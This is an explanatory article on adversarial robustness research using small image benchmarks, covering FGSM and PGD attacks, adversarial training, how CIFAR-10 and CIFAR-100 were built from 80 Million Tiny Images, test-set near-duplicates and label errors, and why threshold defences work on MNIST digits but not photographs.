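# Small Image Benchmarks in Robustness Research: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the Tiny Images Collection

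## What the small image sets are and what robustness means on them

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" or "7". Researchers build one by training a model that has many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, they adjust these numbers until the model's labels agree with the ones people have attached to thousands of example pictures. The pictures and their labels together are called a labelled dataset. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested classifiers on the same few small datasets, with pictures no bigger than a desktop icon, and much of what they know about how classifiers fail was first measured on these datasets.

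A labelled dataset usually has separate training and test pictures. The model learns from the training pictures, and the researcher then counts its mistakes on the test pictures. If the researcher tested it on the training pictures instead, a model that had only memorised them would get a perfect score. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that it labels correctly.

How a dataset is split into training and test sets also matters. MNIST, the oldest of the sets discussed here, consists of handwritten digits from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST intended the digits written by Census Bureau employees for training and those written by high-school students for testing, but the census digits were much cleaner. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that they therefore drew half of each set from each group, so that results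 would not depend on which group was used for training and which for testing. They also ensured that no writer's digits appeared in both sets.

Six small sets matter most for robustness research. The usual larger set to hold against them is ImageNet, a collection of web photographs.

| Set | Year | Pictures | Size in pixels | Numbers per picture | Classes | How many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
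| MNIST | built by 1994, paper 1998 | handwritten digits, grey | 28×28 | 784 | 10 | 60,000 training, 10,000 test |
| CIFAR-10 | 2009 | animals and vehicles, colour | 32×32 | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test |
| CIFAR-100 | 2009 | objects, animals, plants, people and scenes, colour | 32×32 | 3,072 | 100 | 50,000 training, 10,000 test |
| SVHN | 2011 | house-number digits, colour | 32×32 | 3,072 | 10 | 73,257 training, 26,032 test, 531,131 extra |
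| STL-10 | 2011 | everyday objects and animals, colour | 96×96 | 27,648 | 10 | 5,000 training, 8,000 test, 100,000 unlabelled |
| Tiny ImageNet | by 2015 | shrunken ImageNet photographs | 64×64 | 12,288 | 200 | about 100,000 training, 10,000 validation, 10,000 test |
| ImageNet (challenge version) | 2012 | web photographs | varies, about 469×387 on average | about 540,000 | 1,000 | more than 1 million |

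The two CIFAR sets are named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, and their pictures come from a web collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. A "tiny image" there is a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, whereas Tiny ImageNet uses pictures of 64 by 64. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits that Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011) cut out of Google's street photographs for *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*. Stanford University modelled STL-10 on CIFAR-10 but supplied fewer labels and many unlabelled pictures, to encourage methods that can learn without labels. Tiny ImageNet's organisers released no labels for the test pictures, according to Olympus' *Tiny ImageNet* page, so users often quote accuracy on the validation pictures, a second held-back portion.

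Small sets became the default largely because they take little storage, preparation and computing time. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists the download at 163 megabytes, while Lightning AI's *Deep Learning Fundamentals* puts the ImageNet training file at about 138 gigabytes, some 850 times as much. MNIST's creators recommended it to people who wanted to try methods on real data "while spending minimal efforts on preprocessing and formatting". Fast training also makes it practical to repeat experiments. Netzer's group could screen thousands of candidate models on a quick preliminary task before choosing one, and a researcher who retrains the same network five times from different random starts learns how much of an improvement is luck. Robustness work multiplies the computation needed, since its main training method attacks every training picture several times before the model learns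 from it.

Both datasets also had shared baselines. LeCun and colleagues kept a public table of MNIST results, with error rates from 12% for a plain linear classifier to 0.23% for a committee of 35 neural networks. Krizhevsky posted a reproducible baseline for CIFAR-10 with 18% error, or 11% when the training images included altered copies. A newcomer could test an idea and compare it with other people's results within an afternoon.

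All of this assumes what Netzer and colleagues said they expected, that improvements on their benchmark would carry over to the complete street-number reader the digits came from. That is reasonable for clean accuracy on a set cut directly from the application, but much less obviously so for robustness, partly because "robustness" has more than one meaning.

### Three things called robustness

The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ increases as a model with weights $\theta$ assigns less probability to the correct label $y$ of an image $x$. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the average loss small over images from some source $D$. Each meaning of robustness changes a different part of this setup.

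An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The attacker chooses the alteration $\delta$ for that specific picture and classifier, so robustness against an attacker depends on how the classifier handles the worst $\delta$ available.

Robustness to corruptions is accuracy averaged over noise, blur, fog and similar damage. Here $\delta$ comes from a cheap sensor or bad weather and does not depend on the model's weights.

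Under distribution shift, the source $D$ changes between training and use, even if no image is damaged. The data used to build MNIST is an early example. Classifiers trained only on the census digits had error rates under 1% on other census digits and about 10% on the students' digits. Mixing the two sets made the benchmark fairer but also removed the shift.

A network can withstand random noise and still fail under smaller changes designed to fool it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that gave adversarial examples their name, reports tests of a small network trained on MNIST with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Such changes, with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. At size 1, people could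 hardly read the digits, but the network still labeled 51% of them correctly. A good score under random noise is therefore very weak evidence of robustness to attacks, at least for networks like these.

### Threat model, budget and robust accuracy

A claim that a model withstands attacks means little without a threat model, which specifies what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a "black-box" attacker knows much less, perhaps only the kind of network and its training data.

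Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the first half of this as a set $S$ of allowed changes. In the commonest version the attacker may alter every pixel value, but none by more than a budget $\varepsilon$:

$$S = \{\delta : |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every } i\}$$

Mathematicians call this a ball in the max norm, written $\ell_\infty$, although it is shaped like a cube with the original picture at the centre. The altered picture's values must also stay between 0 and 1. Other balls limit the change differently, for example by its ordinary Euclidean length ($\ell_2$), and robustness in one ball does not guarantee robustness in another.

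*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justified limiting the largest change to any single pixel by pointing to the file format. Ordinary image files record brightness in steps of 1/255 and discard anything finer, so a sensible classifier shouldn't react to changes smaller than a step. This argument only covers very small budgets. The standard budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255, is eight steps, or about 3% of the brightness range, and its justification is looser: people still see the same object. Neither argument works for large budgets. As Mądry and colleagues pointed out, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier can be expected to label it correctly.

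Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still labels correctly after the strongest attack tried within the budget. An attack can fail even when another would succeed, so measured robust accuracy can overestimate the true value but cannot underestimate it. The MNIST network that Mądry's group trained to resist attacks had a clean accuracy of 98.8%. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, its measured accuracy fell as the attacks became more thorough, from 95.6% under a one-step attack to 93.2% with 40 steps, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 fresh starts. Researchers later agreed on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so that everyone would put at least the same effort into testing.

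With the set $S$ in hand, Mądry's group could write down what a robust model should achieve:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change to a given picture that makes the loss as large as possible. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst-case loss over pictures from the source. In the outer minimum, the defender looks for the weights that make this average as small as possible. Attack methods search for the inner maximum, and training methods search for the outer minimum. If the worst-case loss on a picture is small, no allowed change can fool the model there. For a neural network, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly in a reasonable time, so everything below is some way of approximating it.

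### Why small changes add up: a linear example

The inner maximum is easy to compute for linear classifiers. Such a classifier multiplies each number $x_i$ in the picture by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if this score is above zero. Changing the picture by $\delta$ changes the score by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. An attacker lowers the score most by changing every number by the maximum allowed amount, $\varepsilon$, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative, so $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. The score then falls by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.

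Put in the numbers for a tiny image. It has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, one for each pixel in each of red, green and blue. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let the budget be 8/255. Then

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \frac{8}{255} \times 3{,}072 \times 0.01 \approx 0.96$$

No single pixel value contributes more than about 0.0003 to the change in score. Together they can change the predicted class of any picture whose score was below 0.96, provided the values have room to move (a value already at 0 cannot go lower). If the same changes have random signs, most of them cancel, and the score typically moves by only $\varepsilon \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 0.017$. An attacker who chooses the signs can therefore move the score about 55 times as far as random noise of the same size.

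Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, in general, changing each of $n$ inputs by at most $\varepsilon$ can move a linear model's score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average weight size. The possible change therefore grows with the number of inputs even when $\varepsilon$ is fixed, though larger images are not necessarily more vulnerable, since weights may shrink as inputs are added. They also attacked a linear model trained to distinguish MNIST 3s from 7s. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

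### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network is not linear, but close to any one picture its loss may be nearly so. There the gradient $\nabla_x L$, the list of how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises, plays the part of the weights. That gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the correct label with respect to the pixels, then moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. This takes one gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make a neural network that had not trained against attacks mislabel 89.4% of MNIST test digits at a budget of 0.25, and a similar network mislabel 87.15% of CIFAR-10 pictures. The CIFAR-10 budget was 0.1 on rescaled pixel values, so it is not comparable with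 8/255.

They took this success as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Later evidence for that explanation is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the separate linear pieces that a network passes through on the way from a picture to its FGSM version. It found more of them than in a random direction, and took this to falsify the theory's basic assumption. That conclusion seems a little strong, because a path with many slight bends can still be nearly straight, and a count of bends doesn't measure how far the path strays. In support of the theory, Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that in convolutional networks (the standard type for pictures) with random weights, a single gradient step flips a two-way decision with probability at least 0.95. For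 typical inputs the step has a length of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $\|x\|$ is the length of the picture as a list of $d$ numbers. The square root of 3,072 is about 55, so for a tiny image the step is roughly a fiftieth of the picture's own length, times a constant that the theorem leaves open. The proof shows that the gradient barely changes over so short a distance, which is a rigorous version of the linear explanation. But it covers only untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth internal functions, not trained classifiers.

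### Projected gradient descent

If the loss does curve within the budget, one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small ones:

1. Start from a random point inside the ball around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or left the range from 0 to 1.
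5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times. A thorough attacker then starts again from another random point and keeps the worst result.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Projected gradient descent is called "descent" even though the attacker increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2/255 and a perturbation limit of 8/255. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 and a limit of 0.3.

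To test how close PGD gets to the true maximum loss, Mądry's group ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, which was practical because the images are small. The runs ended at many different points but at very similar loss values, with no outliers. The group conjectured from this that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. The results are good evidence for those networks but not a proof, and the group acknowledged that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that gradient methods don't find.

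### Adversarial training

Once there is a decent attack, the outer half of the objective suggests a defence. Adversarial training changes ordinary training in one place:

1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. Attack each one, using the model's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, with their original, correct labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, and go on to the next batch.

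The attacks must be recomputed for every batch because the weights have changed since the last one. With 7-step PGD, this takes about eight gradient computations per batch, compared with one in ordinary training. Step 4 relies on Danskin's theorem that, under certain smoothness conditions, the gradient at the worst-case picture gives a correct direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Real networks violate these conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

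In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version that needed less computation, training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM-attacked digits. Errors on FGSM-attacked MNIST digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained with random noise of the same maximum size, and errors stayed at 86% to 90%, so the improvement came from choosing changes that mislead the network. But low error against the attack used in training may mean only that the network has learned that attack. Mądry's group found that when large changes are allowed, a network trained only on FGSM examples can overfit to that narrow set of changes and show no robustness to PGD.

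Training against PGD was a better defense, but it required a large network and lowered accuracy on clean pictures. When Mądry's group trained small networks this way, the networks assigned every picture to the same class. On CIFAR-10, their large network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on clean pictures and 45.8% under a 20-step attack, a result the group called "still far from satisfactory".

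## How CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were made from 80 Million Tiny Images

The two CIFAR sets came from projects unrelated to attacks or corruptions. In the 2000s, most researchers tried to improve image recognition with cleverer methods, tested on roughly 100 to 10,000 images. In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman instead used a very simple method with an enormous number of images. To recognise a new image, their program found the 80 most similar ones in the collection and took a vote among their labels. They wanted to find out how large the collection had to be for this to work.

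### Seventy-five thousand nouns and seven search engines

The group took its vocabulary from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so that "frigate" comes below "ship". They left out abstract nouns, sent the remaining 75,846 to seven image search engines, including Google, Flickr and AltaVista, and downloaded up to 3,000 pictures per noun. After eight months they had 97 million pictures. They then deleted blank pictures and duplicates under the same noun, which left 79,302,017.

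Storing that many pictures at full size was impractical in the 2000s, so the group shrank each one to 32 by 32 pixels as it arrived. They had first checked how much people can recognise at that size. Six people sorted 585 pictures into 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchen, forest or highway. With colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels they got more than 80% right, about 7% below their rate at full resolution, but their performance fell quickly at smaller sizes. In a second test, four people looked for cars in tiny versions of photographs. They missed about 10% of the cars but did better than the best programs of the time, which used the full-size photographs.

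Each picture was labelled with the noun used to search for it, and the label was often wrong. Torralba and colleagues checked 3,526 search results by hand. After roughly the first hundred results for a noun, only about 44% of the pictures showed what the noun named. Labels were more accurate for more specific nouns. The voting method tolerated these errors because a few wrong labels among 80 neighbours rarely agree, and because a vote for "frigate" also counted as a vote for every broader word that covers it. Neither safeguard applies when training and testing an ordinary classifier.

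Sources disagree about how many nouns the collection covers. About 1% of the 75,846 nouns returned no pictures, which leaves the 75,062 that the group gives as the size of its vocabulary. The other common figure, 53,464, comes from a mosaic on the project's website, which had one tile per noun, each the average of about 140 pictures. According to the website's text, reprinted in World Architecture's *80 Million Tiny Images* (2009), the mosaic showed 53,464 nouns and used 7,527,697 pictures, or about 141 per noun. When the three researchers withdrew the collection in 2020 because of its derogatory labels and offensive pictures, they gave 53,464 in their letter as the number of nouns in the whole dataset, as Fox News reported, probably copying it from the mosaic. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, list 76,000 categories, which fits the original paper.

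### How students turned search results into classes

Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, trained networks on about two million images from the collection without using labels, hoping that the visual features they learned would later help a classifier. To test this, Krizhevsky needed a smaller set with reliable labels, and paid students to make one.

Each student received one class, such as "ship", looked through everything the search engines had returned for that word, and rejected whatever did not belong. One search term gave at most about 3,000 pictures and each class needed 6,000, so the students also went through the results for narrower terms from WordNet, such as "cargo ship", "ocean liner" and "frigate". The students therefore decided only whether a picture returned for their class belonged in it, and never had to choose between classes such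 as "cat" and "dog".

Students followed an instruction sheet when deciding which pictures to keep. The main test was whether they would be likely to use the class name if asked for one basic word for the main object. They had to reject pictures with several equally prominent objects, even objects of the right class, as well as line drawings and cartoons, though they could keep fairly photorealistic drawings. They were to accept unusual viewpoints, partly hidden objects and cluttered backgrounds, provided they thought they would have recognised the object without knowing the class in advance. They were also told that wrongly including a picture was worse than wrongly leaving one out.

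The students were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to rush. Krizhevsky's group then checked every label, removed duplicates, and drew 5,000 pictures at random from each class for training, leaving 1,000 per class for testing.

Some of these rules help robustness research a good deal. When researchers measure robust accuracy, they assume that each picture has one correct label and that small changes don't alter it. A picture with one prominent, recognisable object nearly meets this assumption. The same rules also make the set easier than the web pictures it came from. If students threw out the doubtful cats, most of the remaining cats should be fairly far from anything a person would call a dog, which gives a classifier more room for error. A classifier with 45% robust accuracy on such pictures would probably score lower on an unfiltered sample, but how much lower is unknown.

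Krizhevsky left pickup trucks out of both the "automobile" class, which contains sedans and SUVs, and the "truck" class, which contains only big trucks. This keeps the two classes distinct, but it also removes the vehicles that would be hardest to classify. An attacker who wants a CIFAR-10 classifier to label a car as a truck therefore has to overcome a larger difference between the classes than exists among vehicles on real roads.

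The classes in CIFAR-100 don't overlap with the ten in CIFAR-10, and pickup trucks have a separate class. The 100 classes are divided into 20 groups of five similar classes, so a network has to distinguish maples from oaks and boys from men. The rules seem to have been looser in practice than for CIFAR-10, although Krizhevsky describes the method as identical. Students could keep pictures with several objects if the class had a plural name. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, also found line drawings and cartoons in CIFAR-100.

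### Which airplanes and which dogs

Because the pictures were filtered by search term, the mix within each class depends on which narrower terms supplied them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, worked out this mix by matching every CIFAR-10 picture to its original in Tiny Images and looking up the noun it was collected under.

The most common search noun among the CIFAR-10 airplanes is "stealth_bomber". It accounts for 0.92% of the whole dataset, or about 9% of the airplanes, since each class is a tenth of the dataset. "Stealth_fighter" accounts for another 8% of the airplanes. So roughly one airplane in six came from a search for a type of aircraft that few people have seen and that has a very distinctive outline.

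Other classes are at least as lopsided, judging by sums from the table of nouns that Recht's group published. About 68% of the dogs came from searches for lapdogs and toy breeds: Pekingese (under three spellings), Maltese, Chihuahuas and various small spaniels. No Labrador, German shepherd or greyhound appears among the 25 most common dog terms. About 35% of the birds came from searches for flightless birds such as cassowaries, ostriches and emus, and most of the rest came from searches for small songbirds. A third of the cats came from searches for "tabby" or "tabby_cat". Some 4% of the horses came from searches for "dawn_horse", an extinct ancestor of the horse, so these images presumably show reconstructions or ordinary horses at sunrise.

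This skew matters for robustness because robust accuracy is an average over a distribution of images, the $D$ in the training objective of Mądry's group. For CIFAR-10, $D$ consists of the images that search engines returned in the 2000s, filtered by students. A network that withstands attacks on stealth bombers but not on airliners scores higher on CIFAR-10's airplane class than it would on pictures taken at an airport. Telling cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 is in effect telling cats from lapdogs, which may well be harder than the class names suggest. (Krizhevsky's early classifiers already mistook cats for dogs very often, but hardly ever mistook animals for vehicles.) The skew can therefore raise or lower a score. It affects comparisons between two defences less, since both are tested on the same mixture, unless one of them happens to work better on the common subtypes.

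Torralba's group pointed out that objects in web pictures tend to be large and near the centre. Krizhevsky found a matching pattern in the pixel statistics, which are roughly symmetrical from left to right and from top to bottom, and attributed it to the way people take photographs. Good accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise small objects near the edge of a picture, with or without an attacker.

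### Near-duplicates

Separate test pictures guard against memorisation only if none of them is also in the training set, so Krizhevsky's group tried to remove duplicates. They measured the pixel-by-pixel $\ell_2$ distance between pictures and treated pairs below a threshold as duplicates, setting the threshold loosely enough to catch copies that someone had saved again with different compression. The instruction sheet had told students not to worry much about duplicates because of this later step, so removing them depended almost entirely on it.

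Pixel distance is poor at finding cropped, shifted or recoloured copies. Shifting a picture of a zebra one pixel to the left lines up many white pixels with black ones in the original, so the distance is large even though the picture is otherwise the same. Torralba's group had already built a distance measure that allows for shifts, scaling and mirroring, but it is much slower to compute.

The source collection also contained many duplicates. Torralba's group removed them only within the results for a single noun, because finding them across nouns was too difficult. CIFAR-10 then drew on many nouns that mean the same thing, such as "ostrich" and "struthio_camelus", and a search engine may well return the same photograph for both. Synonyms can't be the whole explanation, however, because the cats came from several ("domestic_cat", "house_cat", "felis_catus") yet have the fewest duplicates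 of any class.

Two groups searched for near-duplicates that the pixel test had missed. For every test picture, Recht and colleagues looked at the ten nearest pictures by pixel distance and the ten nearest by a measure of structural similarity. They counted two pictures as near-duplicates if both showed the same object in the same pose. The pictures could differ in zoom, colour, stretch and small shifts, but not in the object's rotation. By this criterion, about 800 of the 10,000 test pictures have a near-duplicate in the training set. Most classifiers labelled between 99% and 100% of these correctly.

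Barz and Denzler trained a small network on the training set and compared pictures by the network's features instead of their pixels. The network had seen shifted and mirrored versions of its training pictures, so its features changed little when a picture was shifted or mirrored. For each test picture, they found the nearest training picture. They then sorted the pairs by distance and had one person classify them as exact duplicates, near-duplicates from the same camera shot, very similar pictures, or different pictures. The annotator stopped after 20 "different" pairs in a row.

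Barz and Denzler found 286 CIFAR-10 test images with a duplicate in the training set and another 39 with a duplicate within the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. For CIFAR-100 the numbers were 891 and 104, or about 10%. The CIFAR-100 cockroach class had 33 duplicates among its 100 test images. CIFAR-100, unlike CIFAR-10, also contains exact duplicates, so they suspect that its creators skipped the duplicate-removal step.

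Barz and Denzler remark on the difference between their count of 286 and the 800 found by Recht's group, but don't explain it. The search procedure seems the more likely reason. Recht's group looked at up to twenty neighbours per picture, while Barz and Denzler looked at one, and their stopping rule left out any duplicates further down the list. Barz and Denzler's definition was not obviously stricter, since they also counted pictures that were only very similar. I would treat 286 as a minimum and 800 as the better estimate for the looser definition, "same object, same pose".

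To measure the effect, Barz and Denzler replaced every duplicate with a fresh picture from Tiny Images and called the result ciFAIR. They trained six networks on the original training sets and tested them on both versions. Four of the six give the picture:

| Network | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on ciFAIR-10 | Error on CIFAR-100 | Error on ciFAIR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 5.26% | 5.77% | 26.05% | 29.24% |
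| WRN-28-10 | 3.89% | 4.25% | 18.95% | 21.48% |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.90% | 4.20% | 18.62% | 21.02% |
| PyramidNet | 3.58% | 4.00% | 17.05% | 19.38% |

Errors rose by about 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CIFAR-100. The networks kept the same order, except that WRN and DenseNet, which had been 0.01 points apart on CIFAR-10, swapped places there.

Memorisation clearly plays a part. ResNet-110 made no errors on the CIFAR-10 test pictures that had a duplicate in the training set, and on CIFAR-100 it misclassified 2.9% of such pictures, against 26.1% overall. But on CIFAR-10 the rise in errors after the duplicates were replaced looks too large for memorisation alone. The increase of 0.51 points means 51 more mistakes, all of them on the replacements, which numbered at most 325. ResNet-110 therefore misclassified at least 15% of the replacements, about three times its usual rate. They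 were evidently harder than the average CIFAR-10 picture, despite the care taken in choosing them.

Both groups measured clean accuracy only. For robust accuracy, a little arithmetic shows how much could be at stake. If a share $d$ of the test pictures are near-duplicates, the measured score is

$$R = d\,R_{\text{dup}} + (1-d)\,R_{\text{new}}$$

where $R_{\text{dup}}$ is the score on the near-duplicates and $R_{\text{new}}$ the score on the rest. Take the adversarially trained network of Mądry's group, with 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy, and suppose that it got every near-duplicate right, even under attack. With $d = 8\%$, its clean accuracy on new pictures would be 86.2%, only about one point lower, but its robust accuracy would be 41.1%, almost five points lower. With $d = 2.86\%$, the count of Barz and Denzler, robust accuracy would fall to 44.2%.

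These are upper limits, since the network surely failed on some of the near-duplicates. There is still reason to expect near-duplicates to raise robust accuracy more than clean accuracy, because adversarial training makes a network much better at withstanding attacks on its training pictures than on new ones. Large networks would gain the most because they memorise more easily.

### Wrong labels and doubtful pictures

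Even labels that people have checked by hand can be wrong, and Northcutt and colleagues later audited the test labels for errors.

Wrong test labels limit the score a network can reach. If a picture of a frog is labelled "cat", a network that recognises the frog under every possible attack is still marked wrong. If 1% of the test labels were wrong, they would lower the score by at most one percentage point, which hardly matters while robust accuracy is far from 100%.

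Wrong labels in the training set do a different kind of harm, and adversarial training probably makes it worse. If a frog picture is labelled "cat", the network learns in ordinary training to give that picture the wrong label. Adversarial training extends the wrong label to every picture within the perturbation budget around it, including pictures close to correctly labelled frogs.

Other pictures may have no clear answer. CIFAR-10H, a dataset by Peterson and colleagues, gives the distribution of people's answers for a picture instead of a single label. Suppose people are split between "deer" and "horse" on an unaltered picture. If a tiny change switches a network's answer from "deer" to "horse", a standard robustness test still counts this as a failure, as it would for any other picture. With CIFAR-10H, a researcher can separate these cases from the ones where a network switches away from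 an obvious answer.

Wei and colleagues created CIFAR-10N by having people relabel CIFAR-10 images. Where a new label differs from the official one, either someone made a mistake or the image is ambiguous, and one cannot tell which from the disagreement alone.

### What the documentation made possible

Researchers found nearly all of these defects because the makers of CIFAR-10 had documented their process. Recht's group chose the dataset for that reason. Krizhevsky had published the instruction sheet, and every CIFAR-10 image had an exact copy in Tiny Images, so the group could look up the Tiny Images noun for each image and repeat the original selection to build a second test set. Barz and Denzler could likewise take replacement images from Tiny Images and judge them by the original rules.

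The makers of CIFAR-100 had not published separate instructions for it, so Barz and Denzler had to infer from the pictures which rules still applied. They accepted some cartoons as replacements because the original contained cartoons. Krizhevsky offers a file, compiled by Sivan Sabato, that gives the position of CIFAR-100 pictures in the Tiny Images collection. The collection was withdrawn in 2020, so tracing those positions back to the source now requires an old copy.

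## MNIST: defences that worked on digits and failed on photographs

Researchers tested many early defences against adversarial examples mainly on MNIST. Several did well there but gave little or no protection on CIFAR-10. Much of the difference arises because nearly every pixel in MNIST is either black or white, a property that has nothing to do with recognising digits.

### What a cut-off does to an attack

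On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the usual attack budget for MNIST lets an attacker change each pixel by at most 0.3. One defence replaces every value below 0.5 with 0 and every other value with 1 before classifying the digit. The attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7, so the cut-off restores both to their original values. If the digit has only pure black and white pixels, the classifier receives exactly the original picture, whatever the attacker did.

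This doesn't work for photographs. A pixel at 0.49 crosses the cut-off with a change of 0.01, well within even the much smaller CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 (about 0.03). A photograph reduced to zeros and ones also loses much of the information a classifier needs.

Pen strokes in MNIST have grey edges, so the images aren't perfectly black and white. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, point out that a change of 0.3 cannot carry a pixel across the cut-off if it started below 0.2 or above 0.8. An attacker who knows about the cut-off will target the greys in between. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, trained a network on digits with the cut-off applied, which takes one line of code, and used no adversarial training. They then attacked it in many different ways. At a budget of 0.3 it kept 64% accuracy, while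 a similar network without the cut-off kept 0%.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that thresholds help in an idealised version of this situation. Each picture has $d$ pixels with values of −1 or +1, and the typical pictures of the two classes are exact opposites. Each pixel matches its class's typical picture with probability $1/2 + \tau$. If $\tau$ is at least of order $d^{-1/4}$, one training picture is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% error on clean pictures. A linear classifier that also withstands changes of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2 d$ training pictures, apart from a logarithmic factor. A threshold in front of the classifier can remove the need for this extra data by turning every negative value into −1 and every other value into +1. If the attacker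 changes every pixel by less than 1, the threshold restores the original picture exactly, so one training picture is enough again. In the group's other model, pixel values vary continuously around the typical picture, and they proved that no learning method can avoid the need for more data. On MNIST itself, adding a thresholding layer to an otherwise unchanged network gave nearly the best known robustness at a budget of 0.1.

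### Thresholds that a network learned

The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD stayed above 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks at a budget of 0.3. The same kind of network with ordinary training scored 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under the one-step FGSM attack. The group inspected the weights of the robust network, which was small enough to allow this, and found that it had learned thresholds that no one had built in.

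Its first layer had 32 filters, of which it used only three, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter looks at one pixel at a time and computes

$$\max(0,\ \alpha x - \beta)$$

With a positive $\alpha$, the output stays at zero until the pixel value passes $\beta/\alpha$, so the attacker gains nothing by changing a pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ below that point. The rest of the network received three copies of the digit, each thresholded at a different value. The output layer had also become biased against certain digits, probably because attackers could easily push other digits into those classes.

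The group then tried building these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled them on every test digit. Schott's group had measured 64% with a plain cut-off, but the two designs differ. The learned filters are flat on only one side of the threshold, so a change to a white pixel still gets through unless later layers cancel it. Adversarial training may have trained the later layers to do that.

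### Making digits greyer and photographs starker

If black and white pixels explain the high scores, greyer digits should be harder to defend and starker photographs easier. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tried both. They blurred the MNIST digits slightly and pushed the CIFAR-10 pixel values outwards with the formula

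$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2} + \frac{1}{2}$$

At $p = 2$ nothing changes, and as $p$ grows every value approaches 0 or 1. At $p = 16$, a pixel at 0.6 moves to 0.91 and a pixel at 0.4 moves to 0.09. People can still recognise the pictures, and ordinarily trained networks classified them almost as well as before. The group then ran adversarial training from scratch on each altered set and attacked the altered pictures with the usual budgets.

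On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.7% at $p = 16$, while the clean accuracy of the same networks fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Attacks therefore caused almost no additional errors. At $p = 1$, which pulls values towards grey, robust accuracy fell to 33.0%. Blurring the digits also lowered robust accuracy on MNIST but hardly affected the clean accuracy of ordinary networks.

The change in scale explains part of this. The two pixels in the example started 0.2 apart and ended 0.82 apart, so the same budget covers about a quarter as much of the gap. But scale isn't the full explanation. Ding's group reduced the contrast of the original and the pure black and white digits until the classes were as far apart, on average, as in the blurred set. Robust accuracy still differed, at about 90% on the blurred digits, 95% on the originals and 98.6% on the black and white ones. They tested other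 explanations as well and did not settle the question.

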